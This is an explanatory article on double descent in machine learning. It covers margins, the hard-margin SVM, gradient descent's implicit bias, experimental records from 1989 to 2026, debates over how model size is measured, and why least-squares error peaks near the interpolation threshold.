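# Double descent and the hard-margin support vector machine

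## Linear classifiers, margins and fitting the training data exactly

Double descent is a pattern in which a machine-learning model's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the model gains adjustable parameters. The error peaks near the size at which the model can just fit its training data exactly, and the second fall often takes it below its earlier low point. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named the pattern in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2019). Textbook statistics explained the first fall and the rise, but the second fall was a surprise because it happens among models that reproduce every training example, including mistakes in the data.

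Neural networks show double descent, but they are too complicated for anyone to calculate their error exactly from first principles, whereas linear models are simple enough. One linear model, the hard-margin support vector machine, is especially useful because a standard training method approaches it even though the method does not explicitly maximize the margin.

### Scores, errors and losses

A supervised learning problem starts with n training examples. Each one pairs an input x_i, a list of p numbers or "features", with a target y_i. In regression the target is a real number, such as a price. In two-class classification it is a label, +1 or −1. A linear model has one adjustable weight per feature, and its score for an input x is

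w·x = w_1 x_1 + … + w_p x_p.

Linear regression uses the score w·x as its prediction, while a linear classifier uses only the score's sign, sign(w·x). The classifier's decision boundary is the set of points where w·x = 0, which is a line through the origin when p = 2 and a flat surface (a hyperplane) when p is larger.

Features can be computed from the raw measurements. Ten measurements plus all their squares and pairwise products make 65 features, and a linear model on those 65 can have curved boundaries in the original ten dimensions. So p can grow while the data stay the same. The overparameterisation ratio κ = p/n measures this growth. A model is overparameterised when it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit the training data exactly.

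A classifier's training error is the fraction of training examples it gets wrong. Its test error is the fraction of new examples from the same source that it gets wrong, and this is the error that matters in practice. Regression uses the average squared difference between the predicted and true values instead.

The number of mistakes is hard to minimise directly, because a tiny change in w usually changes no prediction. Training therefore minimises a smoother function, called the loss. The squared loss is (w·x − y)². The logistic loss, also called cross-entropy for two classes, is log(1 + exp(−z)), where z = y(w·x) is the label times the score. A positive z means a correct prediction. The logistic loss is 0.69 at z = 0, 0.31 at z = 1 and about 0.00005 at z = 10, and it never reaches zero.

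Test error and test loss can behave differently, as Bach (2025) warns in *Learning Theory from First Principles*. Multiplying w by ten doesn't change the sign of any prediction, so the test error stays the same. But a test example with z = −1 now has z = −10, and its logistic loss rises from 1.3 to 10. Bach also shows that the excess test error (the amount above the best achievable) is at most the square root of twice the excess logistic loss. A low test loss therefore ensures a low test error, though a high test loss does not imply a high test error.

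Gradient descent is the basic method for reducing a loss L. It starts from some w(0) and repeats the step

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t)),

where the gradient ∇L points in the direction of steepest increase and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. For the logistic loss, summed over the training set, each step adds to w a positive multiple of every y_i x_i. The multiple is η/(1 + exp(z_i)), so the examples that the classifier gets wrong, or only barely right, pull hardest.

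### The classical account of the U-shaped curve

Imagine drawing many training sets from the same source and training the same kind of model on each. At any given input the predictions scatter around some average. The bias is the gap between that average and the best possible prediction. The variance is the average squared scatter. For the squared loss, as Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk (2021), in *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, set out, the expected test error splits exactly:

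expected test error = bias² + variance + noise,

where the bias and variance terms are averages over inputs, and the noise is the randomness in the targets that no model can predict.

A model with few parameters cannot get close to the true relationship. It may be misspecified, lacking some of the features on which the labels depend, so its bias is high. A model with many parameters can get closer, but it also fits chance patterns in its training set, so its variance is high. Test error combines the two and is therefore U-shaped as the number of parameters grows, with what Belkin and colleagues call a "sweet spot" at the bottom. They quote the usual corollary from a standard textbook, that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

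*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) traces the tradeoff to the statistician Ulf Grenander, who wrote of an "uncertainty principle" in 1952. Stuart Geman and colleagues brought the bias-variance decomposition to machine learning in 1992, with experiments on handwritten digits. Two older methods, nearest neighbours and kernel regression, gave clear U-shaped curves, but variance dipped among the largest neural networks. Geman and colleagues attributed the dip to trouble with convergence and to stopping the training early, and kept their general claim.

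The bias-variance decomposition does not imply that variance must rise as bias falls, because both terms of a sum can fall together. For linear regression, a theorem shows that variance grows in proportion to the number of parameters p, but Neal points out that it assumes XᵀX is invertible, where X is the matrix whose n rows are the training inputs. That assumption fails whenever p exceeds n. The decomposition is also specific to squared loss. The number of classification mistakes does not split as simply, though textbooks apply the trade-off to it anyway.

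Capacity bounds also supported the classical account. They guarantee that the test error is at most the training error plus a term that grows with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers through the origin, the VC dimension is p. Once p exceeds n, the bound is above 100 per cent, so it places no limit on the test error, but a high bound does not show that the error is high.

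The account does not obviously allow for benign overfitting, in which a classifier fits the training labels exactly, including labels that are wrong at random (label noise), while its test error stays close to the best possible. Whether overfitting is benign depends on which exact fit the training produces.

### Many ways to fit the same data

Interpolation means fitting the training data exactly. This requires w·x_i = y_i for all i in regression, and classifying every training point correctly in classification. The interpolation threshold is the smallest model size at which this is possible.

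For regression, fitting the training data exactly means solving n equations in p unknowns. When p is larger than n and the inputs are in general position, there are infinitely many solutions. For a single training example x = (1, 1) with target 2, every weight vector w whose two weights add up to 2 fits exactly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3). These three predict 1, 2 and 5 for the new input (1, 0), and the training data alone don't determine which to choose.

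Sutherland's (2024) lecture notes, *Implicit Regularization and Margins*, describe every exact fit as one particular solution plus some vector q with Xq = 0. Adding q leaves all the training scores unchanged. Setting q to zero gives the minimum-norm interpolator, the exact fit whose weight vector has the smallest Euclidean length. In the example, this vector is (1, 1).

When many weight vectors w fit the training data exactly, gradient descent on the squared loss converges to the one nearest its starting point. Each gradient is a linear combination of the training inputs, so the updates change w only within the span of those inputs, and the component orthogonal to it never changes. Starting from zero therefore gives the minimum-norm interpolator. This is an example of implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach one solution among the many that fit the data equally well.

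Classification is a looser requirement, because only the signs of the predictions matter. The data are linearly separable if some w satisfies y_i(w·x_i) > 0 for every i. If one such w exists, so do infinitely many others, because rotating w slightly or rescaling it by any positive factor doesn't change any of the signs. This can happen even with fewer features than examples.

On separable data, no finite w minimises the logistic loss, because doubling a separating w lowers the loss on every example. Gradient descent therefore makes the length ‖w‖ grow without bound. The direction w/‖w‖ can still converge, and the classifier uses only the direction.

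### The margin and the support vector machine

One way to rank separating classifiers is by how much room they leave. The distance from a point x to the boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖. The margin γ of a separating classifier is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point:

γ = min over i of y_i(w·x_i) / ‖w‖.

The hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) is the linear classifier that separates the training data with the largest possible margin. Sutherland (2025), in the next edition of *Implicit Regularization and Margins*, turns that definition into a simple optimisation problem. Rescaling w changes neither the boundary nor γ, so one may fix the scale by requiring the smallest y_i(w·x_i) to equal 1. The margin is then exactly 1/‖w‖, and making it large means making w short:

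minimise ½‖w‖² subject to y_i(w·x_i) ≥ 1 for every i.

The minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest w that satisfies w·x_i = y_i for every training point, while the hard-margin SVM is the shortest w that satisfies y_i(w·x_i) ≥ 1. Because ‖w‖² is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), the SVM solution is unique whenever the data are separable.

Optimality has a test, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. A vector w that meets the constraints solves the problem if and only if there are numbers α_i, the dual weights, such that

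w = Σ α_i y_i x_i, with every α_i ≥ 0, and α_i = 0 whenever y_i(w·x_i) > 1.

Only points exactly at the margin can have a positive weight. These are the support vectors, and they determine the solution, so removing any other point leaves w unchanged.

To prove that the conditions are sufficient, let w meet them and let v be any other vector that satisfies the constraints. Then w·v = Σ α_i y_i(v·x_i) ≥ Σ α_i, while w·w = Σ α_i, because y_i(w·x_i) = 1 wherever α_i is positive. So ‖w‖‖v‖ ≥ w·v ≥ ‖w‖², and v is at least as long as w. Since ‖w‖² = Σ α_i, the margin is 1/√(Σ α_i).

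Two conventions vary between sources. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, measure the margin as the full gap between the two classes, which is 2γ. They also allow an intercept b, so that the score is w·x + b and the boundary need not pass through the origin. Appending a constant feature of 1 to every input also adds an intercept, but the minimisation then penalises b² along with ‖w‖², which can change the boundary, as Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) note in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. Their own analysis has no intercept.

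In 1995, Cortes and Vapnik recognised that not every separating hyperplane in a huge feature space would generalise. To explain why a large margin should help on new data, they showed that the expected test error of the maximum-margin classifier is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by n. The number of features does not appear in this bound. On real problems they found ratios as low as 0.03, and good test performance in a space of a billion dimensions. However, Bach observes that in high dimensions the number of support vectors typically grows in proportion to n, so the bound need not become small as data accumulate.

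A bound in terms of the margin itself has a similar limit. Suppose the whole source of the data, and not just the sample, is separable with margin γ. Sutherland derives that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the SVM's test error is at most

(2/γ) √(E‖x‖²/n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)),

where E‖x‖² is the average squared length of an input. Again p is absent, at least on the surface. But if each feature has an average square of 1, then E‖x‖² = p and the first term is 2√κ/γ. Theorists often work in the proportional limit, where n and p grow together with κ held fixed. There, for a given γ, the first term never shrinks, however large the training set. A bound like this supports the idea that large margins are good, yet it is far too coarse to trace a curve with a peak in it. That takes an exact calculation.

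### Four points worked through

Soudry and colleagues illustrate their results on a small data set in the plane whose SVM solution is known exactly. Its support vectors are two positive points, (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), and two negative points, (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5). (Twelve further points lie away from the margin and have no effect on the solution.)

Since the constraints involve only the products y_i x_i, one can fold the negative points onto the positive side by multiplying each by its label. The four points become two distinct ones, each appearing twice, and the constraints reduce to

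0.5w_1 + 1.5w_2 ≥ 1 and 1.5w_1 + 0.5w_2 ≥ 1.

Adding the two constraints gives w_1 + w_2 ≥ 1. The shortest vector that satisfies this is w = (0.5, 0.5), which meets both original constraints with equality. Its squared length is 0.5, so the margin is 1/√0.5 = √2, about 1.41.

The KKT conditions confirm the answer. With a dual weight of 1/4 on each distinct point,

¼(0.5, 1.5) + ¼(1.5, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5).

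The weights add up to 1/2, which equals ‖w‖², as required. In the unfolded data, each point and its mirror image can split the 1/4 in any proportion.

Many other classifiers separate these points, since any direction within an arc of about 127 degrees works. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are two examples, each with a margin of only 0.5. The first labels a new point at (2, −1) positive, while the second labels it negative. The SVM gives the point a score of 0.5, so it also labels it positive.

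The example also shows the difference between the two meanings of interpolation. All four points are support vectors, so w·x_i = y_i for each of them and the SVM is also an exact regression fit to the labels. Adding a positive point at (2, 2) does not change the SVM, because the point has a score of 2 and a dual weight of zero. It does make exact regression impossible. The new point is the sum of the two original positive points, so any w that gives each of them a score of 1 must give the new point a score of 2, but its target is 1.

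A model can fit the training data exactly once it reaches a certain size, which depends on n and on the data. Beyond that size many exact fits exist, and the training algorithm selects one. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the hard-margin SVM. For random data from a known distribution, the SVM's test error in the proportional limit has an exact formula in terms of κ, and this formula gives the shape of the double descent curve.

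## The double descent curve: what was measured and how model size is counted

### Observations before 2019

Physicists and pattern-recognition researchers had published curves of this shape for three decades before Belkin and colleagues named it. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace the curves to 1989, when F. Vallet and co-workers trained classifiers on artificial data by minimum-norm linear regression, treating the labels as numerical targets. As the number of examples grew, the test error fell, rose to a peak and fell again.

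Vallet plotted a learning curve, which keeps the model fixed and varies n. The 2019 plots are feature curves, which keep the data fixed and vary the number of features p. For linear models the two are closely related, because the error depends mainly on the ratio of n to p. The physicists plotted the error against n/p, which is 1/κ. In 1990 Manfred Opper and colleagues proved that, in particular settings with p tending to infinity, the error of the minimum-norm solution falls as soon as n/p moves away from 1.

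In 1998, Marina Skurichina and Robert Duin added features made of pure random numbers to a model with p = n and found that performance could improve, which makes little sense if extra parameters only add opportunities to overfit. In 2000, Duin published feature curves on real data that look much like the 2019 ones. Sources differ slightly on the exact starting point. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, credits a different 1989 paper, by Opper and colleagues. The older literature called the bump "peaking", and *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, lists that term alongside the newer model-wise, epoch-wise and sample-wise double descent, which refer to curves over model size, training time and training-set size. Some curves have two peaks, which *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) calls *triple descent*, although the test error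 often does not fall before the first peak.

In Duin's early experiments the linear SVM's error had no peak, and Opper's theory gave none for the "perceptron of optimal stability", a close relative of the SVM. Loog and colleagues infer that some losses may not produce double descent. But *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) cites later work that found a peak in feature curves with both the squared hinge loss and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), which soft versions of the SVM minimise. That peak is typically at κ below 1. The results for margin-based classifiers were therefore mixed, and the exact error formula is needed to determine when a peak appears.

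### The 2019 experiments

Belkin and colleagues needed a model whose size they could vary from very small to very large on the same data, and they mainly used random Fourier features. Each feature is a wave, exp(i v·x), whose frequency vector v is drawn from a normal distribution and then fixed. Training sets only the weights of a linear model on p such features, by minimising the squared loss. Past the interpolation threshold, they use the minimum-norm interpolator.

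The data were 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. As the number of features p grew, the test error first followed the textbook U-shaped curve. It then rose to a peak at p = 10,000, the number of examples n, where the classifier was no better than guessing. Past the peak, the error fell below the lowest point of the U. The limit of infinitely many features, a kernel machine that can be computed directly, had a lower test error than every finite p. The peak was also at p = n on photographs, house numbers, speech and newsgroup text.

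The norm of the weight vector also peaked at p = n and then shrank. In a one-dimensional example, Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points exactly with random ReLU features, functions of the form max(v₁x + v₂, 0). With 40 features the fitted curve was jagged and the norm, scaled by √p so that the two models can be compared, was about 695. With 4,000 features the curve was much smoother and the scaled norm was about 159.

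They explain the second descent this way. Past the threshold, a larger set of features contains more exact fits, and the shortest of them can be shorter. If short weight vectors correspond to smooth functions, and the truth is smooth, the larger model predicts better. For labels without noise they prove a version of this. If h* is the true function and h is any exact fit, then with high probability the largest gap between them is at most

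A exp(−B (n/log n)^(1/d)) · (‖h*‖ + ‖h‖),

where d is the number of input dimensions and A and B are constants. The minimum-norm fit makes the second factor smallest. The first factor, however, is nearly useless for images. With d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, raising n from 10,000 to a million increases (n/log n)^(1/d) by less than 1 per cent. The theorem supports a preference for small norms without accounting for how well these models did on real data.

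They then trained all the weights of a neural network with one hidden layer of H units on 4,000 MNIST digits. Each of the ten outputs has to match its own target on every example, so an exact fit means satisfying 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 equations. The network has 795H + 10 parameters, which reaches 40,000 at about 50 hidden units, and the peak appeared near there. Below this threshold, they started each network from the weights of the next smaller one to keep training from getting stuck. Above it, they used random starting weights. In a control run with random starting weights at every size, the curve was noisier, but both descents were still clear.

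Decision trees also produced a double descent curve. A tree uses yes-or-no questions to split the data into groups, called leaves, and makes a single prediction for each leaf. Belkin and colleagues first let one tree grow more leaves until it fitted the training data, then averaged more and more fully grown trees into a random forest. The test error peaked at the switch from growing one tree to averaging several. Gradient boosting, which adds small trees in sequence to correct earlier mistakes, behaved similarly.

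Belkin and colleagues give several reasons why so few people had noticed double descent. Classical statistics worked with small, fixed sets of features, and where it used richer models it nearly always regularised them (restrained the fit, for example with a penalty), which flattens the peak. People used random Fourier features to save computation, but these save computation only when p is far below n. In neural networks the peak is narrow, and practitioners usually stop training when held-out error stops improving, often before the network fits the training data exactly.

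### Deep networks: width, training time and more data

Results on small networks and linear models left open whether modern architectures behave this way. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Deep Double Descent* by varying the width k of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network. Here k is the number of filters in the first layer, which is 64 in the standard version. They trained a network of each width for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing 15 per cent of the training labels with random wrong ones. As k grew, test error fell, rose and fell again, peaking at the width where training error first came close to zero.

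Label noise makes the peak more prominent, but it is not always necessary. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, ResNets had a peak even with the original labels. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, the curve only flattened out near the threshold, and the plateau turned into a peak as label noise increased. Nakkiran and colleagues think that noise is a stand-in for misspecification. They support this with a thought experiment in which the wrong labels come from a deterministic rule too complicated for the network to learn. A perfect predictor would then make no errors, but the network would face the same difficulty and the curve would look the same.

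Plotting test error against training time gives a similar curve. With noisy labels, the test error of a sufficiently wide network fell early in training, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, and fell again with further training. For a medium-sized network, one that could barely reach zero training error, test error fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. For the smallest networks, test error kept falling.

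The most surprising result was that more training data sometimes made a model worse. Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to translate German into English using either 4,000 or 18,000 sentences. For some model sizes, the larger training set gave a higher test loss. More data generally lowers the whole curve, but it also moves the peak to the right, because a model has to be larger to fit more examples. A model well past the peak with 4,000 sentences can therefore be at the peak with 18,000. On CIFAR-10 the two effects roughly cancelled over a range of widths, so four times as much data brought no improvement.

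In the reported experiments, most of these effects disappeared when training stopped at the best moment, and extra data never hurt in that case. One exception was ResNets on CIFAR-100 without added noise, where the peak in test error as width increased remained even with optimal stopping.

### Effective model complexity

Width, training time and training-set size are different things to vary, and Nakkiran and colleagues wanted one quantity to cover all of them. They define the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure T as the largest number of examples that it can fit almost perfectly:

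EMC(T) = max { n : average training error of T on n examples ≤ ε }.

The procedure includes the architecture, the optimiser and the length of training, so training for longer raises the EMC of the same network. For random Fourier features with squared loss the EMC is p, but for a linear classifier, which only has to get the signs right, it can exceed p.

They hypothesize that any change that increases the EMC lowers the test error when the EMC is well below or well above n, but may raise or lower it when the EMC is close to n. If so, anything that makes the training set harder to fit should move the peak toward larger models. Label noise, extra examples and data augmentation (training on shifted and mirrored copies of the images) all did this. The VC dimension cannot be used to make this prediction because it doesn't depend on the actual labels or the training procedure.

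The hypothesis is loose in places, as the paper acknowledges. It gives no principled way to choose ε and uses 0.1. It does not specify how far below or above n counts as "sufficiently" far, and it does not explain what determines the width of the critical zone in between. This weakens the hypothesis as a scientific claim. Either outcome is allowed inside the zone, and since nobody can say in advance where the zone ends, a contrary result could always be attributed to a wider zone. The EMC also does not predict the height of the peak. It is best used as a good rule for finding the peak, and applying it requires training the models.

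### A third turn under heavy noise

Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman report in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* that, with enough label noise, the test loss eventually rises again after the second descent as networks widen. They call this the final ascent. It means the best model has an intermediate width, even among very large models. They saw it in ResNets and vision transformers on CIFAR, in one case with only 20 per cent label noise, and in a network trained on car photographs with naturally occurring labelling mistakes.

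Their theory uses a linear model on p random combinations of d input measurements, with a ridge penalty, a multiple of ‖w‖², to keep the weights small. They split the variance into a part that would remain with noiseless targets and a part due to noise of variance σ². As p grows, the first part rises and then falls, while the noise part only rises, from zero toward σ²d/n. When σ²d/n is large enough, the rise in the noise part outweighs the fall in the other terms, and the total starts to rise.

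Stronger regularisation makes the final ascent more pronounced, even though people use it against noise. Part of the reason is in the formula from Xue and colleagues. As the penalty goes to zero, the noise term becomes (σ²d/n) · min(p/d, 1), which stops growing once p passes d. A penalty lowers this term at moderate widths, which improves the best loss there, but the term then keeps growing at widths where it would otherwise have levelled off. Xue and colleagues think earlier work, including Nakkiran and colleagues', missed the effect because it did not look at regularisation in this way.

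The theorem assumes that n grows much faster than both d and p, so κ tends to zero and the model never fits its data exactly. It therefore cannot show by itself that the loss rises again among interpolating models. The evidence for that comes from the network experiments and from simulations with n/d between 0.5 and 4, where the ascent also appears. The final ascent does not appear when n/d and the penalty are both small.

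### Diffusion models and analog circuits

Research since 2025 has extended the record to quite different systems, including diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. The training algorithm adds random noise to an image, and the network learns to predict that noise, which is a regression problem. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) found a peak, but in a different place than in the usual double descent curve and with a worse outcome beyond it.

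They trained networks of 29,000 to 240 million parameters on small grayscale photographs of faces, giving each of n images m fixed noise patterns. Each image has d = 1,024 pixels, and the network must predict the noise in each, so an exact fit means matching n × m × d numbers. The peak came at roughly that many parameters, which is about 17 million for n = 2,048 and m = 8. In a simpler random-feature model that they could solve exactly, the peak is at p = nm, but the test loss already starts rising at p = n, whatever m is.

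Past the peak, the loss fell again but settled above its earlier minimum, which Urfin and colleagues call malign overfitting. The network's implicit bias still finds a well-behaved function that fits the training targets, but with many noise patterns per image, that function steers noisy pictures back to the training images, so the network memorises them. With one noise pattern per image (m = 1), the random-feature model has ordinary double descent and ends below its first minimum, but the harm is already visible by m = 2. Real training uses fresh noise on each pass, which amounts to an m of around 2,000, so the peak would lie at enormous model sizes and practical models would be on the slope leading up to it.

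When training stopped at the optimal time, the peak in test loss vanished and the loss fell steadily with model size. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of image quality, still had two descents under the same stopping rule. The experiments cover one dataset of small images, so they are weak evidence for a claim about diffusion models in general, though the exact solution of the simpler model agrees with them on the main points.

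Dillavou, Rocks and colleagues (2025) looked for double descent in hardware in *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent*. Their network has 32 transistors that act as adjustable resistors, and local circuitry tunes them without a processor computing gradients. Its size is fixed, so they varied the number of training points from 1 to 64. The task was to separate two classes in the plane by a straight line, with 7 per cent of the training labels flipped.

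The test error rose without a peak as the number of training points fell, but the test loss, a squared version of the hinge loss, did peak. Near the peak the circuit drew very sharp boundaries to fit every point, so its mistakes on new points were extreme, and the loss weights extreme mistakes heavily. Whether this counts as double descent therefore depends on whether one plots the error or the loss. The authors give the peak as 6.4 parameters per training point (five points) in one place and 5.3 (six points) in another, whereas theory for large classifiers puts the transition at 0.5. They attribute the difference to the circuit's small size, the two-dimensional inputs and the fact that resistances cannot be negative. Simulated networks with seven or eight parameters had similar curves, which makes this explanation plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The peak appeared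 only with a training protocol that kept the error signal from shrinking below the circuit's imperfections, not with the standard one.

### What belongs on the horizontal axis

Most of these plots measure model size by parameter count. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that this choice creates the second descent in the non-neural models. They re-examined the 2019 experiments with trees, boosting and linear regression and found that in each one the way of adding parameters changes partway along the axis.

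Trees are the clearest case. A single tree cannot have more than n leaves, so to keep adding parameters Belkin and colleagues had to start adding trees. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. Adding leaves to a fixed number of trees gave a U-shaped curve or one that fell and levelled off, while adding trees with a fixed number of leaves only ever lowered the error. The double descent came from adding leaves first and then switching to adding trees. Curth and colleagues could move the peak or remove it by switching earlier.

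Comesaña Cimadevila (2025), in *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning*, repeated this test on genomic data, predicting whether tuberculosis bacteria resist the drug isoniazid from 500 samples. The error peaked when leaves and trees increased in sequence. With a single tree, the squared error fell from 0.137 at 2 leaves to 0.107 at 20 and rose to 0.194 at 500, while adding trees of fixed size lowered it steadily. This agrees with Curth and colleagues, but it is weak evidence. The paper also gives an error of 0.145 for what seems to be the same 500-leaf tree. Its feature table has 765,413 rows, one per genetic variant rather than one per sample, so it is unclear whether 500 leaves come close to fitting the data exactly.

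Linear regression is harder to analyze this way because p seems to be the only thing that changes. Curth and colleagues start from the fact that the minimum-norm interpolator lies in the span of the n training inputs, so the method fits only n coordinates however large p is. They prove that it gives the same predictions as a two-step procedure that builds n new features from the inputs alone and then runs ordinary least squares on them. Each extra feature adds a fitted coefficient until p = n, after which extra features only improve the n features built in the first step.

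They then separated the two roles by fitting only a chosen number of principal components (the directions in which the inputs vary most). Increasing the number of fitted components gave a U-shaped error curve. Adding raw features while holding that number fixed only ever lowered the error. By alternating between the two kinds of increase, they produced curves with several peaks, some at p greater than n, and second descents in models that never fit their training data exactly.

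They therefore replaced the count of parameters with an effective number. All three methods predict by taking a weighted sum of the training targets, f(x) = Σ sᵢ(x) yᵢ. If the targets carry independent noise of variance σ², the prediction has variance σ² Σ sᵢ(x)². The effective number of parameters for a set of inputs is n times the average of Σ sᵢ(x)² over that set. On the training inputs, this equals p for ordinary least squares with p below n, and n/k for averaging the k nearest neighbours.

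In the one-example problem from earlier, the training input is (1, 1) with target y, and the minimum-norm solution is (y/2, y/2). At the training input the prediction is y, so the weight on the target is 1 and the effective number of parameters is 1. At the new input (1, 0) the prediction is y/2, so the weight is 1/2 and the effective number is 1/4, though the model has two parameters. More generally, past the threshold the effective number stays at n on training inputs but falls on new ones as p grows. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective number on new inputs, the double descent curves became U-shaped. The measure needs no test labels, and in a boosting example they used it to pick a good model from several that all had zero training error.

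The folded curves are less impressive given that the effective number of parameters is, up to a constant, the variance of the predictions. Variance is also a component of the error, so it is not very surprising that error rises with the effective number when variance dominates. The replotting usefully shows that extra features reduce variance past the threshold, but it does not explain why they do.

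Wilson also thinks that parameter count is a poor measure of complexity, but extends the argument to neural networks. One alternative is effective dimensionality, Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α), where the λᵢ measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions around the trained weights and α is a constant. It roughly counts the directions that the data determine. Wilson reports that in a ResNet and in a linear model, this number rises up to the threshold and then falls along with the test loss. Curth and colleagues object that a closely related measure does not fall in linear regression once p exceeds n. They are right, at least for a fixed α and features of fixed scale. In that case the nonzero λᵢ are the eigenvalues of XXᵀ, and each extra feature adds a matrix with no negative eigenvalues to XXᵀ, so neither the λᵢ nor the effective dimensionality can fall. Any fall in a linear model must come from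 how one scales α or the features.

Wilson's other alternative is how far one can compress the trained model. Suppose a description of the model takes C bits. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, ignoring a small correction,

test error ≤ training error + √((C log 2 + log(1/δ)) / (2n)).

A network that fits 50,000 images exactly and compresses to one kilobyte would have a guaranteed test error of at most about 24 per cent. If it compressed only to a megabyte, the bound would exceed 100 per cent and be uninformative. The parameter count does not appear in the bound, and Wilson cites work in which larger networks on the second descent compress better than smaller ones. For one network with millions of parameters, the bound on test error for CIFAR-10 was 16.6 per cent. These are only upper limits, and a decrease in the bound does not prove that the error falls for the same reason.

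Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, also use compression theory, but they keep width on the axis and split the loss into parts. They prove that the excess test loss is at most the sum of four terms. One term is the extra loss from using a single best-fitting model instead of averaging over all plausible models, weighted by how well they fit. They suspect that this term causes the peak. They tested this by training image networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with random labels, where the best prediction gives all ten classes equal probability and has a loss of log 10, about 2.303. Near the threshold, ordinary training gave a loss of 8.659, while an approximate average over models gave 2.303. This supports their suspicion but doesn't settle it, because the theory provides only an upper bound and the averaging is approximate.

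The test error of minimum-norm regression climbs as p approaches n, whatever the axis is called. Curth and colleagues could move the peak only by changing the method from the minimum-norm fit to a regression on selected components. Gradient descent from zero on the squared loss produces the minimum-norm fit, so the same change of role occurs at p = n. Curth and colleagues describe their work as complementary to the theory that uses raw parameter counts, and they do not cover deep networks. In the ResNet experiments, the width changes while the optimiser and the number of epochs stay the same, so nothing obvious switches partway. Explaining these results with two kinds of complexity would require finding the second one inside the network, which Curth and colleagues suggest as future work.

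The stronger objection is that double descent may have little practical relevance. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), a position paper, points out that double descent is generally absent from studies of how language models improve with size. The peak can exist even if models in practical use never reach the regime where it occurs. For linear models, the parameter count p has a clear advantage as a measure of size because it is the number of unknowns, which can be compared directly with n, the number of equations. The height of the peak depends on how nearly redundant the equations become as p and n approach each other.

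## Why the error peaks: least squares near the interpolation threshold

When two of the equations w·x_i = y_i are nearly redundant, a small error in one target causes a large error in the weights. For example, with two features, training inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and true weights (1, 0), both targets should be 1. If noise changes the second target to 1.1, the only exact fit is w = (1, 1), so an error of 0.1 in a target causes an error of 1 in a weight.

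Suppose we add a third feature that is unrelated to the target and happens to equal 1 for the first input and −1 for the second. Many weight vectors now fit the data exactly, and the shortest is about (1.05, 0.05, −0.05). It is 0.09 away from the true weights, while the two-feature fit was 1 away. The useless feature helped because the two inputs no longer point in almost the same direction. The peak and the second descent in linear regression come from this effect, repeated over many examples and features.

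### How gradient descent reaches the minimum-norm fit

Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the training inputs, and y the list of targets. For the squared loss ½‖Xw − y‖², gradient descent repeats

w(t+1) = w(t) + η Xᵀ(y − Xw(t)).

Each update is a linear combination of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero stay in the span of the inputs. If exact fits exist, the weights converge to the minimum-norm interpolator w. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) proves this for any η up to 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX. Any other exact fit is w + q with Xq = 0. Since q is perpendicular to every training input, it is also perpendicular to w, so ‖w + q‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖q‖² and w has the smallest norm.

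The singular value decomposition of X also gives the speed. It supplies perpendicular unit vectors v_j in weight space, perpendicular unit vectors u_j in the space of targets, and singular values s_j ≥ 0 such that Xv_j = s_j u_j. After t steps from zero, the component of w along v_j is

(1 − (1 − ηs_j²)^t) · (u_j·y)/s_j.

The first factor tends to 1, so the final component is (u_j·y)/s_j. If s_j is small, this amplifies any noise in the targets, though gradient descent takes many steps to get there. In the two-feature example the squared singular values are about 2.005 and 0.005. With η = 0.4, the distance to the final value shrinks fivefold per step in the strong direction and by 0.2 per cent per step in the weak one. Stopping early leaves the weak direction mostly unfitted, which keeps most of the amplified noise out of the solution.

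### Why the smallest singular values vanish near p = n

Suppose the targets are y_i = w*·x_i + noise, where w* holds the true weights and the noise has variance σ², and suppose the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The excess risk, meaning the average squared error beyond the unavoidable σ², is then ‖w − w*‖². Noise contributes σ²F to it, where F is the sum of 1/s_j² over the nonzero singular values s_j, and a single tiny s_j can dominate this sum.

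Nakkiran's *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) gives an idealised example of how a tiny singular value arises. It starts with p − 1 perpendicular training inputs, each of length √p, the typical length of an input with p such features. All singular values then equal √p. One more random input adds a dimension to the span, but nearly all of its length lies in the span of the others, and only one coordinate, typically of size about 1, lies outside. The smallest singular value drops from √p, or about 32 when p = 1,000, to about 0.7.

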